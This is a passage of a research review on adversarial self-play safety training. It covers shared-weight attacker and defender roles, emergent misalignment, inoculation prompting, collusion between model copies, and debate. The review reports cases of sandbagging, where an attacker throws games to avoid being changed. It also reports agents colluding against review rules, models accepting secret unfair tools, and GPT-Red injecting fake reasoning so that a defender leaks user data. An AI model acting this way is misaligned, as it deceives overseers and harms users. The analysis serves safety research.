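Keeping the roles evenly matched takes more work with separate weights. If the defender improves much faster, nearly every attack fails and neither role learns much. Developers can adjust each role's learning rate, but there is no settled way to choose the rates. *The Attacker in the Mirror* set the defender's rate at three times the attacker's, while the main Qwen run in *Reflections and Fragments* used the reverse ratio. For Gemma, the two rates were equal, and in one configuration the trained defender refused 17.1% of innocent requests. La Malfa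 and colleagues suspect that the attacker had stopped improving and begun to overfit.

They also changed the reward so that a weak attacker would not make the defender look strong. The judge distinguishes a genuine attack that the defender refused from an attempt that posed no threat. The rewards for progress during the conversation cancel, and the two roles' remaining rewards add up to −0.3 in the first case and −1 in the second. The extra loss discourages weak attacks, but it also means the game is no longer exactly zero-sum.

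Separate weights do not make training stable either. When La Malfa and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight ABS model with a rank-32 adapter, it was working after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100. It then answered only 3.2% of XSTest's safe questions acceptably, and 98.4% of HarmBench attacks counted as successes. They report that a collapsed model typically outputs a string of exclamation marks, so many of those successes may have been nonsense that the classifier did not recognise as a refusal. Training was also erratic in AdvGame's GRPO version, where the defender's reward declined late in training even though the two models shared no weights.

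## What one role learns and the other role inherits

Training one role can change the other role's behaviour even if their updates never cancel out. This role leakage can happen in three ways. The model may gain a skill that carries over, as when practice at building attacks helps it recognise them. It may pick up a disposition, so that a reward for causing harm, or for refusing, also changes its behaviour outside the rewarded role. Or one role may be able to predict the other's plan because it would have made the same plan itself.

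### Skill

Attack and defence probably use some of the same parts of the network, since La Malfa and colleagues found that the two roles' gradients were slightly aligned once they removed the rewards. This finding doesn't show that training the network to attack makes it better at defending.

Liu and colleagues found that a model trained only as a defender quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its training prompts, but resisted fewer outside attacks than the self-play model on most tests. They attribute this to overfitting to a fixed set of attacks. A steady supply of new attacks would cure that overfitting whether the attacks came from the same network or a separate one, so the result can be explained without any transfer of skill between the roles.

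A better test would train a model only to attack and then measure how well it defends. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker-only model, but their main safety comparison leaves it out. The nearest evidence comes from software, where Wei and colleagues found that training a model only to write bugs made its repairs worse. That is evidence against automatic transfer between roles, although the model may have lost some repair skill through lack of practice.

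### Harmful training that spreads

The evidence on disposition is much stronger, though most of it comes from outside self-play. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow harmful training produces broad harmful behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of only 47.4% for such models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

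Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, one that paired the same requests with secure code and one that kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment, which suggests that whether misalignment spreads depends on what an answer implies about the assistant's intentions.

Even harmless training text can cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some after training a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

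A red-team attacker writes text meant to cause harm and earns a reward when it succeeds, but it does so because its instruction asks for attacks. Its training therefore resembles the teaching control more than the original insecure-code dataset. But the teaching control is less reassuring than it first looked. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on it and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the same questions were placed inside a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

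### Naming the behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses the difference between the original dataset and the teaching control. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when they use the model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls this method the leading defence against emergent misalignment.

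Tan and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles training one model in two roles. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model later answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French, because the instruction had limited the effect of the Spanish training to contexts where it was present.

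The same method worked on insecure code, examples of cheating at tasks and the odd tastes. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated emergent misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A closely matched instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors in it had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model shows a trait with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is an internal score and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. Training on an example that has the trait pushes $z$ up by an amount proportional to

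$$\frac{d}{dz}\log \sigma(z) = 1 - p$$

If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Consistent with this, another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that instructions that draw out a trait more strongly before training also suppress it more afterwards. It also reports a case where the instruction drew out the trait so strongly that training reduced it.

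### How far a role prompt does the same job

An instruction such as "you are the red team" also names the behaviour that follows. But self-play uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from text it wrote itself, so the calculation changes. If outputs with the trait earn $r_1$ on average and outputs without it earn $r_0$, the expected push on $z$ is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Training puts little pressure on the model to become more willing to attack if it already attacks almost every time it is asked, because nearly all the outputs being compared are attacks. The reward then mostly affects which attacks the model writes. The pressure is greatest when $p$, the probability that the model attacks when asked, is 0.5, so a model that refuses half the time would be pushed hardest toward willingness to cause harm. On this simple account, a role prompt best confines the attacker's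 disposition to that role if the model was already willing to attack under that prompt before training.

Self-play also trains the model on both harmful and safe behaviour, a contrast that many fine-tuning experiments lack. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs, whose requests contained a meaningless trigger string, and 6,000 secure programs, whose requests did not. The model was misaligned when the string was present and aligned when it was absent. When the string preceded every insecure example and there were no secure examples, the misalignment still spread. Self-RedTeam names the behaviour in the attacker's instruction, and the defender's share of each batch shows the model behaving safely without that instruction.

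Confining a disposition to one context doesn't remove it, and prompts that resemble the context can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues measured misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 on the same general questions with and without such cues:

| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
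| Insecure code for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Answers matching Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

For the first two rows, the cue was only an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. In the last experiment, the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, 31% of the models' answers to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler". With it, most of the models almost never gave that name unless the prompt was used again, when they gave it nearly every time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also often elicited the name, though the rate varied widely between models.

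A prompt can bring back behaviour learned in training even if its wording differs from the training prompt's, or its meaning is the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it puts the network in an internal state closer to the one it was in during training, and that this similarity predicted the effect better than comparing the texts did. A user who asks for help with security testing might put a shared-weight model in a state close to its attacker role without knowing the attacker's instruction.

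Self-play may leak less than these experiments suggest, because the model trains on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for them. When the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, 11.6% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned with the prompt restored, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from a Qwen model. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning. Training on self-generated answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data, as Self-RedTeam does, also reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

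Liu and colleagues' safety benchmarks measure whether the defender refuses harmful requests and answers innocent ones, so they do not show whether the attacker's training affects answers to unrelated questions. One could test this directly by asking a shared-weight model the general questions from the emergent-misalignment work with no role prompt, with the attacker's instruction, and with paraphrases of that instruction. One could then repeat the questions with a defender trained against an attacker that had separate weights.

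### Which traits the two rewards favour

A trait can spread through reinforcement learning without anyone rewarding it directly, if it tends to occur in outputs that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s) + \mathbb{E}[\,w\,\Delta s\,]$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an output shows the trait, $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$, and $w$ is how much more common the update makes that output, scaled to average 1. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait become more common. The other term covers changes in a given output's trait score, which can happen when the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network.

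The paper tested the equation on internal features of a language model over 20 training steps. It froze the layers that produced those features, which made the second term zero. The equation accurately accounted for the changes, and a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common.

In a game between attacker and defender, willingness to cause harm correlates with reward in the attacker role and with punishment in the defender role. If the network relies on the same trait in both roles, the two pressures may partly offset each other, but if the role prompt splits that trait, the network may learn a separate habit for each role. Working out what the judge will reward helps the network earn reward in both roles, so updates from both could strengthen that behavior.

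The second concern has some theoretical support. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. Apollo's summary covers reinforcement learning in general and does not mention opposed roles. Two roles in one game also provide far less variety than the many environments such arguments usually concern.

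Predicting particular side effects is harder. Researchers fine-tuned models to have more or less of each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the others, then invited outsiders to predict the results. According to megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, the winning entry's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, or 0.28 if its blank answers counted as predictions of no effect. The highest achievable score was about 0.85. Intuitions about side effects, such as how attacker training affects a model's honesty, therefore deserve little confidence.

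### Refusal training and the attacker

The defender's dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse, can also carry over to the attacker. Paulus and colleagues started their attacker from a model without refusals so that it wouldn't refuse to attack, and OpenAI did the same in its smaller experiments. A shared network can start with this difference only if its prompts already make it refuse as defender but not as attacker.

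Self-RedTeam's reward discourages the attacker from refusing. Suppose all the reward amounts are 1 and the attacker replies to a harmful request with a refusal. The classifier labels that text harmless, so the attacker loses the bonus for preserving the request's intent, and the defender answers it easily. The attacker's total is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2, while a genuine attack that the defender refuses earns 0. But training can reinforce only the attacks that the model writes, and a model that always refused would never write one.

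Removing refusals from a shared network helps the attacker at the start of training but weakens the defender. When Liu and colleagues did this with Llama, the model initially refused only 1.4% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench. Self-play raised the refusal rate to 84.6%, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary Llama model after the same training.

It is less clear whether learning to defend weakens an attacker during self-play. Attack success fell as Self-RedTeam's training continued, but either a better defender or a worse attacker would cause that. The attacks became more unusual. The untrained model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 24.7 on self-play attacks and 8.6 on those from the attacker-only model. Unusual attacks aren't necessarily strong, and La Malfa and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam's attackers were weaker than attackers with their own adapters.

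### Predicting an opponent with the same weights

Self-RedTeam hides each role's reasoning from the other, but shared weights may make some of it predictable. The attacker could use its own likely response to a draft attack to predict the defender's, and the defender could recognise a disguise that it would have chosen as the attacker.

Experiments with separate models show that an attacker benefits from knowing how the defender will respond. The exploiter that beat KataGo used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. OpenAI gave an untrained helpful-only attacker a tool for trying draft attacks on the defender and seeing its responses. The attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attack after each attempt than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of attempts.

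GPT‑Red also learned to imitate its target's reasoning. In one simulated case, it wrote a false search result that looked like the defender's private reasoning and included an invented policy allowing the release of user data. The defender treated this text as its own reasoning and ran the command that sent the data out. This imitation should be easy for an attacker with the defender's weights, since it would only have to write in its own style.

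These results show what an attacker gains from access to its opponent, but they don't measure how much of that access comes from sharing weights. Researchers could test this by comparing how well a model predicts the responses of its own defender role and those of an equally capable separate model. During training, better predictions might produce stronger attacks, or the defender might get good at spotting attacks disguised by its own network and remain vulnerable to those disguised by other people.

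### The attacker inside the released model

When both roles share weights, the model a developer releases is also the trained attacker. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the instruction that puts it in the attacker role, but anyone who downloads the weights can give it any instruction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks their method generates could be used against less secure models.

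The model can still play the attacker after training. Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for attacker and defender, and when La Malfa and colleagues tested its attackers against untrained models, some of the attacks succeeded. Safety Self-Play's attackers, which also share weights with their defenders, beat GPT-4o more than half the time. These tests deliberately put the model in its attacking role, so they don't show how easily an ordinary user could reach that role by accident.

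Further safety training might suppress the attacker, but probably not completely. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them again on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. When the prompt included the cue from the original training, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without the cue. Training the model to refuse the attacker's instruction might work better on that exact wording than on paraphrases.

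A separate attacker adapter can be deleted before release. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on models that learn to cheat at tasks. When a monitor detected cheating, they directed the resulting update to a designated set of weights, which they removed after training. This prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, while the models still learned the intended tasks. The experiments used small models and simple monitors. An attacker-defender game does not need a monitor to find attacks, because the role label already identifies every one.

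Deleting the attacker's adapter removes only what attacker training added. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, given a prompt and a single attempt, roughly matched human red-teamers at prompt injection, and a general model keeps that ability even if its developer withholds an attacker. The gain from attacker training can be modest. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the adapter raised the attacker's success rate against the untrained defender by only about five percentage points.

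## Cooperation between copies against the training goal

Researchers use "collusion" for two different problems. Training can drift, without any planning, towards behaviour that is rewarded in both roles, as when a discriminator that shares weights with a generator becomes more lenient. This drift depends on the sum of the two rewards. A capable model might also hold back deliberately because it expects its copy in the other role to reason the same way, which depends on what the model knows and what it is trying to achieve.

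### What the two roles can share

In an exactly zero-sum game, the attacker's return $J_A$ and the defender's return $J_D$ always sum to zero, so there is no joint gain for training to drift towards.

In practice, the rewards are usually not zero-sum. OpenAI describes the rewards in GPT‑Red's training as "typically asymmetric". For example, if the defender ignores a planted instruction but fails at the user's task, neither side is rewarded.

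In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues separate their reward into an opposed part $U$ and a common part $C$:

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}(J_A - J_D), \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}(J_A + J_D)$$

The attacker's return is then $U + C$ and the defender's is $-U + C$. If the attacker gets −0.8 and the defender 0.5, for example, the common part is −0.15. In their game the common part depends only on the judge's final verdict:

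| Verdict on a malicious conversation | Common part $C$ | Sum of both returns |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | 0 | 0 |
| The attack makes partial progress | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The defender refuses a genuine attack | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| The attacker poses no real threat | −0.50 | −1.00 |

A learner that maximised the sum of both returns would therefore prefer partial harm to every other outcome, including a successful defence. This is an inference from the reward values. La Malfa and colleagues do not report that it happened, and the two roles in their setup have separate adapters.

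The training rule also discourages cooperation between the copies. Each role's update covers only the text that role wrote and uses only that role's reward, so the attacker is not rewarded for raising the defender's return. The defender's own return still includes the part of the verdict reward that both roles share, which is 0.25 higher for partial progress than for a refusal. But the defender also loses 1.5 times the judge's progress score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above about 0.17 therefore cancels the 0.25 gain, unless the part of the verdict reward on which the roles are opposed favours partial harm.

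La Malfa and colleagues also prove a limit on the effect of the common part, $C$. If neither role can gain by changing its strategy under the real reward, neither can gain more than the range of $C$ by doing so in the purely opposed game. They give that range as 0.50, but the values of $C$ run from −0.50 to 0.10, so it should be 0.60.

Shared rewards aren't always a hazard. In Self-RedTeam, the two players' combined reward comes only from the bonuses for correct formatting and faithful rewriting. A learner that maximised it would collect both bonuses and have no reason either to collude in producing harmful answers or to prevent them.

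### A learner that cooperates with itself

When both sides of a game can gain by cooperating, a learner that plays both can learn to cooperate without planning to. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove this for a very simple learner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other player with 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. In repeated play, cooperation can survive because players can respond to earlier moves.

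The learner is a table of eight numbers, one for each move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each number $Q(s,a)$ estimates the long-run value of making move $a$ in situation $s$. Both players choose moves from the same table, and after each round the algorithm updates one entry using player 1's reward:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

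Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is the weight given to a reward one round later. With $\gamma = 0.6$, each player's discounted rewards add up to 2.5 if both always defect and 7.5 if both always cooperate.

Suppose both players start by defecting, but the table's initial estimates for cooperating are optimistic, at 3 after mutual defection and 5 after mutual cooperation. Repeated defection lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual defection towards 2.5. Once it falls below 3, both players switch to cooperating. At first they defect again in the next round, because defecting still has the higher estimate after mutual cooperation. This alternation lowers that estimate towards 4.4, and once it falls below 5, they cooperate permanently.

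Because the players share a table, they always choose alike if they never make random moves, so the table never records the 4 points that a lone defector would get. But the outcome doesn't depend entirely on this. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to players that occasionally move at random, and they observe similar behaviour in neural networks. The learned strategy, which cooperates after matching moves and defects after differing ones, is also a true equilibrium, because a player who defected would get 4 and then 1 before cooperation resumed, for a discounted total of 4.6, while continued cooperation would bring 4.8 over the same two rounds.

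Separate learners can collude too. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) trained pairs of pricing algorithms, each with its own table, in a simulated two-seller market. The pairs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When an algorithm faced one from a different training run, the collusion disappeared and prices fell to roughly those of a one-round equilibrium, because each algorithm had learned to respond to the particular rival it trained with. Letting the algorithms see only their own past prices forced them to learn simpler patterns, and in some markets collusion then survived a change of partner.

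For adversarial training, this suggests that tacit cooperation between attacker and defender might not continue after training. Once released, the defender faces outsiders who aren't cooperating with it. The lasting damage would be its vulnerability to attacks it never learned to resist.

### The argument from copies

Deliberate coordination starts from the idea that two identical reasoners facing the same prisoner's dilemma will find the same arguments persuasive and make the same move. The only possible results are then 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect, so both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

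The usual objection is that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting scores one point more whatever the copy does. Decision theorists disagree about whether a choice should count as evidence of what a copy will do. Either way, the argument for cooperating is weaker when the copies can choose differently, as they can here because language models sample their text at random and the attacker and defender receive different instructions. If the other player makes the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating scores an average of $3q$ and defecting scores $4 - 3q$, so cooperating is better only when $q$ is above two thirds.

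*Program equilibrium* shows that players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when each submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 3 points. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. A model playing both roles can't normally inspect its opponent's weights, although it might know from its training setup that they are its own.

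In an exactly zero-sum game, two copies cannot both gain by colluding, so they would need a shared goal outside the game to have a reason to do it. For instance, a model that wanted to avoid being changed could write only attacks that it already resists as defender. It would have to know that training the defender also changes the attacker's weights, and care more about preventing that change than about its reward as attacker.

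Some plans would also require the two roles to coordinate. Self-RedTeam hides each role's reasoning from the other, so the attacker would have to put a signal in the attack, or both roles would have to work out the same signal independently. Losing on purpose is easier because only the attacker has to change its behavior.

### Why training resists thrown games

The main reply is that training each role on its own reward selects against losing on purpose. If the attacker sometimes loses deliberately and sometimes tries to win, its genuine attacks get more reward, so the update makes them more likely.

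The training pressure against throwing games, like the pressure on a model's willingness to attack, is strongest when the attacker throws half its games and tries to win the rest. If throwing always loses and trying always wins, the pressure on an attacker that throws 99% of its games is only 4% as strong as at that peak, or 20% if the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, as Self-RedTeam's does for each role. An attacker that throws every game produces no genuine attacks to reinforce, so the pressure vanishes. Genuine attacks also often fail against a strong defender, which weakens the pressure further by reducing the difference in reward between trying and throwing.

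The reply is therefore strong against a model that starts throwing games during training, but weaker against one that already does so consistently when training begins. La Malfa and colleagues' extra penalty for attacks that pose no threat adds some protection because it can favour a serious failed attack over a feeble one, but it can't create successful attacks for the model to learn from.

### Whether models treat copies differently

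A model can't act on the argument from copies unless it believes it is playing against a copy of itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested what happens when models are told this. Two models played a game for 20 rounds. In each round, each model received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which grew by 60% and was split equally. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, but if both contributed everything, each got 16 points instead of 10.

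In half of the games, the prompt falsely told each model that it was playing itself. In the others, it described the opponent only as another AI agent. The real pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In the first experiment, the models received reminders of the opponent's identity every round and gave reasons before contributing. The second used reworded prompts without either feature. These are the changes in average contribution when a model believed it was playing itself, for games in which both players had the same instruction:

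| Model | First experiment, favour the group | First experiment, favour yourself | Second experiment, favour the group | Second experiment, favour yourself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

Superrational players would contribute more under both instructions. In the first experiment, the selfish models did contribute more, but the models told to favour the group contributed less. Most of the effect disappeared with the new prompts. The models rarely discussed playing against themselves, so their written reasoning doesn't explain the pattern.

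Long and Teplica then had four real copies of one model play together. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to favour the group, contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it was told that the other players were copies. Qwen3, instructed to be selfish, also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 with the same instruction stopped contributing earlier. GPT-4o's behaviour did not change significantly.

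Those models had the answer in their prompts. Evidence that models can recognise their own output unaided is mixed. Long and Teplica's review reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that models could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people. They also report that Davidson and colleagues found that models could not consistently pick out their own answers to questions.

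Cooperation between copies also doesn't prove that they recognize each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that the more cooperative models in its prisoner's dilemma tests always cooperated with a player who always cooperated, but cooperated much less often with one who always defected. Two such models could cooperate indefinitely just by responding to each other's moves.

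### One model playing two colluding agents

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies pairs of agents run by the same language model. In each episode, both agents check a piece of Python code and then decide whether to accept the other's work. Under the rules, they may accept only after reading the complete log of that work, but the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and messages are limited to 200, so the only verdict that follows the rules is to reject. However, the reward is for correctly judging whether the work was sound, which usually favours accepting. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

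Cahyono tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and saved 15 histories for each at the point where a pair had colluded twice. He then resumed each history under different conditions, so that every comparison started from the same past. The share of collusive episodes afterwards was:

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
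| Reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was necessary to start the collusion, but the agents' record of past episodes kept it going. The agents were not just repeating their last moves, because when Cahyono cut the histories before any collusion and changed the rule to allow summaries, agents that had mostly rejected switched to accepting almost immediately.

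He also replaced one agent by wiping its memory or by bringing in a different model. While the reward continued, collusion often returned within five episodes:

| Agent that kept its memory | GPT-6-Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 12 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 7 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

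Copies showed no special tendency to collude in the runs where a newcomer replaced one partner. GPT-6-Luna colluded more readily with DeepSeek than with a fresh copy of itself, and how quickly collusion developed depended mostly on how willing the newcomer's model was to accept summaries. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner had been replaced made no difference, and none of its 146 stated reasons mentioned the replacement.

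These agents seem to have adapted to a shared incentive without reasoning about copies. The collusion was fairly benign. Once complete logs could fit in a message, the agents rejected deliberately faulty work in all but 2 of 135 cases. Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent such behaviour is in general. No weights changed during the experiment, so it shows what a model can pick up from a conversation but not what training would reinforce.

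Copies may have an advantage in coordinating when they can't communicate. Cahyono cites a study by Aharon and colleagues in which models from the same family were more likely to converge on the same choice without communicating. An attacker and a defender that hide their reasoning from each other are in a similar position, except that their tasks differ.

### Willingness to form a secret alliance

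Different models will collude as well. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had models choose partners from among other models in two four-player games, one a bluffing card game and the other about a shared orchard. They offered one player either a private channel to a partner or secret strategic advice, and described the offer as unfair to everyone else. The alliance began only if the chosen partner also agreed.

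Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted when the description didn't mention that the tools were unfair. Claude then accepted the private channel every time and the advice 49% of the time.

In one control, the researchers offered tools that were openly available to everyone. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them, so it had refused the earlier offers because they were unfair. Claude refused even these tools. In a second control, the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points and survival. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. The eight models with downloadable weights behaved exactly as before.

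A model willing to collude can still fail to find a partner. In Zeng and Rudzicz's study, GPT-4.1 sent 97% of its advice-alliance offers to Claude, which declined them all, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. Two copies of a model that accepts such offers would not have this problem, but the study did not test this. Its models also received a ready-made tool for colluding, which a training game doesn't normally provide.

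### Adversarial training itself

Liu and colleagues report no collusion between Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender. The defender's win rate on harmlessness levelled off near 100% during training, which could also happen if the attacker were losing on purpose. But the trained models resisted more attacks from outside the game, so the defender had become more robust.

The attacker may have held back somewhat, since Self-RedTeam's attackers were weaker than those with their own adapters in La Malfa and colleagues' tests. But the smaller attacker tended to give advice instead of attacking, which suggests the simpler explanation that it was confused about the task.

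The closest documented case of drift is probably the single-model version of R-Zero, which kept rewarding its solver for agreeing with itself as its labels became less accurate. However, R-Zero is only partly adversarial, its two-copy version eventually declined too, and neither result suggests that the drift was intentional.

To look for thrown games, researchers can test attackers against earlier defenders as well as the current one. An attacker that is improving should beat old defenders more often, even if its success rate against the current one stays flat. OpenAI ran this test in its smaller experiments with separate models and found that later attackers were almost always better against every saved defender. Running it on a shared-weight model would require only saved checkpoints, with an old copy defending and newer copies attacking.

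## Debate between two copies of one model

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate at OpenAI in 2018 as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents argue before a human judge, and the researchers suggested using the same weights for both agents.

Both agents see the question and state an answer, and they may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without running the debate.

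Suppose two agents debate where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point still in dispute, because the first agent has already raised the passport problem.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives an example. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, it claims that five of them are no larger than 10. The honest debater challenges that claim, because there are only four. The dishonest debater must then defend a narrower claim, that there are two primes between 5 and 10.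 The judge can check those few numbers and find that only 7 is prime.

In theory, narrowing the dispute through debate makes a weak judge much more powerful. If the judge is a program limited to quick calculations, a single agent can convince it only of answers the judge can check directly (the complexity class NP). With perfect play, a debate can settle much harder problems (the class PSPACE), such as who would win a long board game. The OpenAI researchers call this an analogy, since people aren't programs and real agents don't play perfectly.

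"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test of the game on handwritten digits. The judge, a fixed neural network, identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Both players chose their pixels by tree search, without a trained network, so the experiment tested the rules of debate but not the effect of shared weights.

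### Why the two sides might share weights

Self-play appealed to the OpenAI researchers because each agent would face a steadily improving opponent, as in Go. They wanted the two debaters to share weights so that they would be equally capable, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

Speaking first or last gives an agent an advantage even when both agents are equally able. The researchers suggest having both agents speak at the same time, or holding two debates with the order reversed. Either change makes the game symmetric, like rock-paper-scissors, so the two sides' updates to a shared strategy should add up instead of cancelling.

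*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a later theoretical argument for self-play. For problems with a suitable debate protocol, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher payoff, even with limited computing time. This result doesn't require the debaters to share weights, and it doesn't show that training will find the honest strategy.

The agents could also learn that strategy and then lose it. The OpenAI paper describes a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. With shared weights, the forgetting affects both sides at once, so a lie that works for one copy will probably work for the other.

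### What copies know about each other

A copy might also be unusually good at exposing its opponent. This matters because Barnes and colleagues found, in debates between people on physics problems, that dishonest debaters could avoid exposure by being vague.

In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total need not rise. If it means the ice and the air inside it, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step its opponent attacked.

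The proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy's context doesn't include the objection that follows, so it can't adapt its answer to it. If the copy answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the step that the copy's answer makes false. If it doesn't, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

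Cross-examination doesn't require the two sides to share weights, because a developer can copy any AI debater. But an argument may contain far more details than anyone could ask about. To find the flaw in such an argument, the honest debater must predict how its opponent would answer questions that nobody asks. In their theoretical argument, Barnes and colleagues assume the honest debater can do this because copies "know everything the other knows".

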